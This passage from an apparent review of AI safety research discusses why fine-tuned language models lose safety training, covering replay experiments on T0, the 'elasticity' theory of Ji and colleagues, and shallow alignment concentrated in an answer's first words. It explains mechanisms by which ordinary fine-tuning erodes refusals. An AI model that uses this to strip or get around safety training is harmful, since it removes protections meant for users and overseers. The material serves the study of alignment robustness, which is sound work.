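Two months after the InstructGPT paper, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) reported a more encouraging result in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They taught T0, the instruction-tuned version of T5, eight new tasks in sequence, including writing haiku, simplifying text and imitating the style of well-known Twitter users. While training it on each task, they replayed 1% of the data from every earlier task.

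On average, the final 11-billion-parameter model reached 99.8% of the best score from fine-tuning on each task alone, and the three-billion-parameter model reached 98.0%. The larger model also kept most of its ability on 12 datasets it had never trained on, where average accuracy fell from 65.6% to 64.4%. Replaying some tasks can therefore protect related skills that the replayed data doesn't cover.

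Replaying 1% of T0's original training data meant that old examples made up roughly a third of the new training mixture. The original training covered 50 datasets, which the researchers adjusted to 100,000 examples each, so 1% was about 50,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for a new task. In the BERT study, "1% replay" meant 100 old examples for every 10,000 new ones, which may be why it worked much less well. However, in tests with one new task at a time, T0 also stayed almost perfectly stable at 0.25%, when old data made up about a ninth of the mixture.

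Without replay of earlier training data, T0 catastrophically forgot its earlier abilities. This is consistent with models losing safety behavior when they are fine-tuned on harmless data with few or no refusals. A company that fine-tunes someone else's assistant usually can't replay the original safety data because it has no access to it. Scialom and colleagues did not test safety behavior, but their result on the 12 datasets gives some reason to hope that replaying a sample of refusals would also protect refusals on other subjects.

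They also tried to find out why replay worked so well. A much smaller T5 model also retained most of what it learned, as did a T5 model without instruction tuning, so neither large size nor instruction tuning was necessary. A network with random starting weights barely learned the tasks. The researchers credit pretraining, as Mehta and colleagues had for BERT.

### The compression argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why alignment in particular is so easy to lose. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that after further training a model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data.

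The argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model to store text in fewer bits by giving short codes to words the model rates as likely and long codes to words it rates as unlikely. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a dataset better therefore compresses it into a smaller file.

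The theory treats the model as a compressor of limited capacity for three datasets at once: the pretraining data, the much smaller alignment data and a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. As the new set grows, the compression of the two old datasets changes at different rates:

rate of change for alignment data ≈ constant × k × rate of change for pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If k is 10,000, compression of the alignment data changes 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches much less.

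The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution in each. The researchers name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory. They also interpret an increase in their measure as worse compression, but the measure is a constant minus the compressed length, so an increase should mean better compression.

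A more basic problem is that the theory ignores the order of training, treating the model as if it had trained on all the data together. Order was decisive in the BERT experiments, where the model lost nearly everything about the first of five classification datasets and almost nothing about the last. The datasets were the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained the copies on each other's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. They take this as a sign that models resist moving away from pretraining. But an earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict, which would also lower the loss.

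In the other experiment, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B first learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and were then trained on up to 2,000 negative reviews. Models with more positive training started out more positive but became negative faster and ended up more negative. More training on a behavior would normally make it last longer, so this is the best evidence for elasticity. The pattern also appeared when negative training came first, and when safe and unsafe answers replaced the reviews. The behavior trained first initially declined faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

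However, negative reviews teach the opposite of positive ones, so a rapid fall could come from new learning rather than a return to pretrained behavior. Harmless fine-tuning doesn't contradict safety training as directly, so a test with unrelated data would be more relevant. The effect of size also seems to conflict with the findings of Ramasesh and colleagues, whose larger networks forgot less of one fine-tuning task while learning another. Their second task differed from the first but wasn't its opposite, which may explain the disagreement.

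### Why refusals are easier to lose than general ability

The older research explains much of the difference without assuming that models generally tend to return to their pretrained behavior. Harmless fine-tuning data consists of ordinary language, so training on it incidentally rehearses much of what the model learned in pretraining, including grammar, reading and common knowledge. Once Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had removed the safety examples, almost nothing in their data rehearsed refusal.

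If this is right, general abilities should also suffer when new training data leaves them out. InstructGPT got worse at French translation after training on mostly English prompts, which fits that expectation. A skill that few fine-tuning examples use may be lost as easily as refusal behavior.

Other causes are harder to find in the older work. Safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer, so a small change in how answers begin can undo it. Suppose a model always chooses the most probable opening, and assigns a probability of 55% to a refusal and 45% to a helpful answer. If fine-tuning moves ten points from the refusal to the helpful answer, the model goes from always refusing to never refusing. A benchmark average over thousands of varied questions rarely changes so abruptly. Instruction data may also teach a model to comply with every request, because every example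 in the data shows compliance.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including elasticity, shallow alignment and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data. The last resembles the finding by Ramasesh and colleagues that forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar. Harmless and harmful requests often have the same form ("Explain how to..."), but they need different responses.

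Earlier research therefore anticipated the loss of safety behavior. By 2019, researchers had shown that a fine-tuned behavior can disappear during unrelated training and that replay reduces the loss, though they had not tested refusals. Earlier research only partly anticipated the survival of pretraining habits. The BERT experiments showed that pretrained skills last, but no one could have predicted from them that RLHF would leave InstructGPT's default toxicity almost unchanged while making its answers much more truthful.
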